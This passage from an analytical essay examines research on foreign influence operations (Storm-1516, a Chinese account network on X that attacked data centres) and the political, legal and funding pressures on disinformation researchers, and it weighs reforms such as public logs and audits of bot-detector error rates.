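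The method assumes that nothing else caused the rises. This is safe to assume for posts about a Bugatti, but less safe for accusations of corruption, which sometimes surged without a new Storm-1516 story. The study also did not test whether anyone changed their mind. Earlier research on Russian campaigns had found no effect on attitudes or votes. Warren and colleagues argue that a campaign can still succeed if politicians mistake heavy posting about a topic for their supporters' opinion.

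Bots do not seem to have played much part in the Storm-1516 campaign. Viginum, a French government unit that tracks foreign information campaigns, analysed 77 Storm-1516 stories and found no widespread use of bot networks. Warren and colleagues' results were similar or stronger when they left out the fifth of users with the fewest followers, who are more likely to be bots. A bot detector would therefore have missed most of the campaign, which supports the sceptics who think researchers have paid too much attention to bots.

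The design is also practical now that X's data is expensive. Warren told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that the team mainly needed counts of posts, which commercial services can supply without the text of every message. But researchers cannot tell from counts alone which accounts work together.

Storm-1516 remained active in 2026. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes an attempt to weaken international trust in the Baltic countries' ability to defend themselves. DFRLab, part of the Atlantic Council, was one of the four partners in the Election Integrity Partnership.

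France's Viginum does not depend on grants that another agency could cancel. But its staff work for a government with a stake in the debates they monitor, which is a drawback for anyone who shares Ajit Pai's concerns.

### X and the 200,000 Chinese accounts

On 27 August 2026, X said it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted about American AI and energy policy, according to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. The posts blamed AI data centres for higher electricity prices and strain on the power grid. X acknowledged that the debate over these issues was legitimate.

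X published screenshots but did not name the accounts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted that the company gave no details about the operators, their ties to China, the posts' reach or what the other accounts were doing. It also reported that X had suspended the offending accounts, but the passage quoted by Deseret News (2026) says only that X takes such attempts seriously and suspends accounts that violate its authenticity policy.

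The story spread despite the missing details. X's post received 3.2 million views, and the next day Axios ran *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). The Washington Free Beacon, which had started the Truthy affair, also covered the announcement. *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* reported that the announcement had heightened concern in Congress about Beijing using the issue to divide Americans.

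Darren Linvill of Clemson reconstructed part of the network using a platform that keeps data from suspended X accounts. According to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026), Linvill searched for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Many posts linked to real news about an auction held by PJM, a power grid operator, and others carried AI-generated cartoons of data centre owners getting rich. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. X therefore seems to have largely dealt with the campaign months before announcing it in August.

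Linvill concluded that "no real humans saw these posts". His evidence doesn't quite prove that, because people can see a post without liking or sharing it. He also identified only about 59 of the 200 accounts, through one hashtag. But he had been looking for a Chinese campaign on this subject for months, and in June had told Michigan Public, "We haven't found much" (*The theory taking the rich by storm*, 2026).

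OpenAI had already described what may be the same network. The company banned a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who posed as Americans and criticised data centres (OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026)). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) lists #capacityauction among their hashtags. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, said that "the debate existed already" and that China was trying to interfere in it, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). OpenAI needs data centres, so it had an interest in exposing a foreign campaign against them, but its finding that the campaign gained little traction does not serve that interest.

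Nobody could judge the network's reach from X's announcement, because the number of accounts measures the operators' effort. To estimate the audience, researchers would need the posts' view counts and dates. Accounts in such networks often like and share one another's posts, so researchers would also need a list of all the accounts to subtract that activity and see how real people responded.

Twitter had provided much more data on the six networks it removed before the 2022 midterms. Those networks mostly failed, but DiResta reports that their most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements. Only a full set of posts would show whether an otherwise unsuccessful network had a similar hit in 2026. She faced the same difficulty in October with the rumour that Ukrainian strikes had silenced Russia's bots. In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (2026), she wrote that the evidence did not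 support the rumour and that shrinking access to data made it harder to check.

DiResta supported removing the Chinese network, but warned against using it to dismiss Americans' real objections to data centres. She wrote that some people on the left had made that mistake with "Russian bots" after 2016.

### The State Department's distinction between exposure and censorship

Sarah Rogers, the State Department official who published the "GEC files", welcomed X's announcement as a shift towards "counterspeech and exposure". She had similarly said in May that the government was using AI to trace foreign propaganda without blocking it. She argued that the public needs tools for judging what is authentic, but no "centralized thumb on the scale" (Jewish Insider's *Public diplomacy head Sarah Rogers touts Trump admin’s balance of free speech* (2026)). She also counted "genuine anti-American propaganda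 operations by foreign actors" among the real problems that provoke "misguided, censorious responses" (Rogers's *Written Testimony of Sarah B. Rogers* (2026)).

Her department has been looking for ways to do this work. In May 2026 it asked companies about software that could identify influence networks, detect deepfakes and link online activity to behaviour offline (State Department's *Digital Analytics for Countering Foreign Adversarial Propaganda* (2026)). According to DiResta, one of the department's contractors advertised in August for researchers to support Rogers's organisation by mapping social and bot networks and working with academics.

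Rogers's distinction is sensible because exposing a fake account gives people more information and does not stop anyone from speaking. By her standard, much of the work that critics attacked was not censorship, including Truthy's research and Stanford's analyses of networks that platforms had already removed. She can still consistently object to reporting Americans' posts to platforms. But her standard does not fit X's conduct well, because the company suspended accounts and revealed very little about them.

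Exposure can also draw officials into domestic politics. In May, Rogers criticised "Western leftists" for sharing what she called fake propaganda about the war in Iran. Pai's objection to the government judging political messages applies to that remark as much as to a research grant.

### Lawyers, money, data and university support

The Researcher Support Consortium launched at George Washington University in September 2024 and offers universities, funders and researchers resources for dealing with harassment. Iyer (2024) reported on the launch in *Protecting Researchers from Harassment is Critical to Preserve Academic Freedom*. Will Creeley of FIRE, a free-speech organisation, said its defence fund gives researchers at public universities 40 hours of legal help. Alex Abdo of the Knight First Amendment Institute recommended that researchers outside universities get insurance.

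Forty hours of legal help is enough to answer a threatening letter, and having it might persuade someone to publish a finished paper. It would cover little of a case like Hines v. Stamos, which lasted three years. Stanford's staff would not have qualified for the help because the university is private. Lawyers can try to narrow a congressional demand for documents, but neither they nor insurers can stop Congress from making one.

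Private funding protects a project from cancellation by a federal agency, but it does not protect researchers' emails. Linvill said his hub "had to hand all of our emails to Jordan's office", and Clemson's student newspaper, The Tiger, attributed the request to the hub's relationships with government agencies. The hub had also won a $953,000 Justice Department grant for research on disinformation campaigns. Mike Benz's Foundation for Freedom Online told The College Fix that taxpayers were funding technology "designed to monitor their speech". Clemson replied that the work concerned scammers and demonstrably false media, and did not judge who was right in authentic political disagreements.

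Relying on the Knight Foundation is also risky, because a change in its priorities could hurt several centres at once. Foreign money would make them less dependent on Knight, but it would invite accusations like those that led NSF to suspend funding at Berkeley.

Europe's Digital Services Act addresses the loss of data by requiring platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union to give qualified researchers access to public data. Researchers can also apply through a national regulator for nonpublic data if they disclose their funding and study certain risks to the EU. A project on Chinese bots in an American debate about electricity would be hard to justify as research on those risks.

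The right is also hard to enforce. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The US government opposes much European regulation of platforms as censorship, although letting researchers study posts does not require anyone to remove them. The Act cannot protect an American researcher from a subpoena or a noncitizen from deportation.

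Universities could remove some of the fear by promising in advance to pay for lawyers and to renew contracts on academic grounds. Kate Starbird said at the consortium's launch that, as a tenured professor, she had security that many colleagues lack. A promise would help most if it covered students and staff on short contracts. It would also help the academics Jackson described, who withheld finished work for fear of legal costs. But a university might break the promise if the government threatened all its federal funding.

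### Reforms that would have answered the complaints of 2014

Of these protections, only private funding addresses the critics' objections. Pai objected in principle to the government paying people to sort political messages, so only a change of funder would have satisfied him.

Answering the charge that Truthy singled out conservatives required open methods and published error rates. The researchers could have reported error rates separately for liberal and conservative memes, and had people of both parties label the examples without knowing who else had judged them. Critics would have lost one of their best arguments if the rates were equal, and the researchers could have corrected the classifier if they were not.

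Such a test needs a lot of data. Suppose a bot detector wrongly marks 1% of one party's human users and 2% of the other's. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need roughly this many human accounts from each party:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.98)}{(0.02 - 0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

Auditing all 366 of Truthy's labelled memes would cost money, so critics who want an audit have a reason to support funding it. Openness also has risks, since bot operators can learn from a published method and people wrongly listed as bots in public can be harmed. Researchers could reduce both risks by publishing error rates and letting independent auditors inspect the labels privately.

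Politically mixed grant review would be harder to arrange than politically mixed teams of labellers. NSF would have to ask scientists about their politics, which many would resent and which could raise First Amendment problems. Mixed labelling teams would also address bias where it enters the data.

Smith's complaint about suspended accounts would have been the hardest to answer. Keeping the research separate from flagging accounts would have made little difference, because publicity seems to have led to the suspensions. The researchers could have left out the accounts' names, but then others could not have checked their examples.

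### Reforms that would have answered the complaints of 2020

The complaints about the Election Integrity Partnership concerned what happened to posts after researchers found them. At a US House hearing on reauthorising the State Department, one speaker called for First Amendment safeguards on the department's future activities. A ban on passing Americans' posts to universities would be one such safeguard.

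It would have stopped the Global Engagement Center's 15 tips and, if it covered state and local officials, most of the 16% of tickets that came through the Center for Internet Security. It would not have affected the 79% that the partnership's own staff opened. Officials could still have reported posts directly to platforms, as O'Handley v. Weber allows. A direct report makes clear who sent it, which would help a user who later has to prove in court that an official caused a restriction. However, a county clerk who sees a false polling date would lose the help of people who know how to trace it.

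A public log would have answered the complaint about secrecy. It could have listed each reported post, who reported it, the rule it seemed to break and how the platform responded. The partnership's tickets became public only three years after the election. With a log in 2020, nobody could have credibly claimed that the partnership had got 22 million tweets censored, and Stanford could not have denied that its analysts recommended removals. Jill Hines could have learned without a lawsuit that there was no record of anyone reporting her post to Facebook. The partnership could have delayed some entries and removed names to avoid spreading threats or private information.

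Separating research from flagging posts to platforms, as the University of Washington's centre now does, would have protected the work better. It would have answered critics such as Jonathan Turley, who do not object to the research itself. But a platform might not notice a published analysis until after people had voted.

As a compromise, a panel of reviewers from both parties could have judged disputed cases, such as true stories with misleading framing. If the partnership had reported those posts only when reviewers from both sides agreed, it would probably have reported fewer of them. The panel would have struggled to keep up on election day, when the partnership handled 142 tickets, so ordinary staff would have had to handle urgent cases such as false voting dates.
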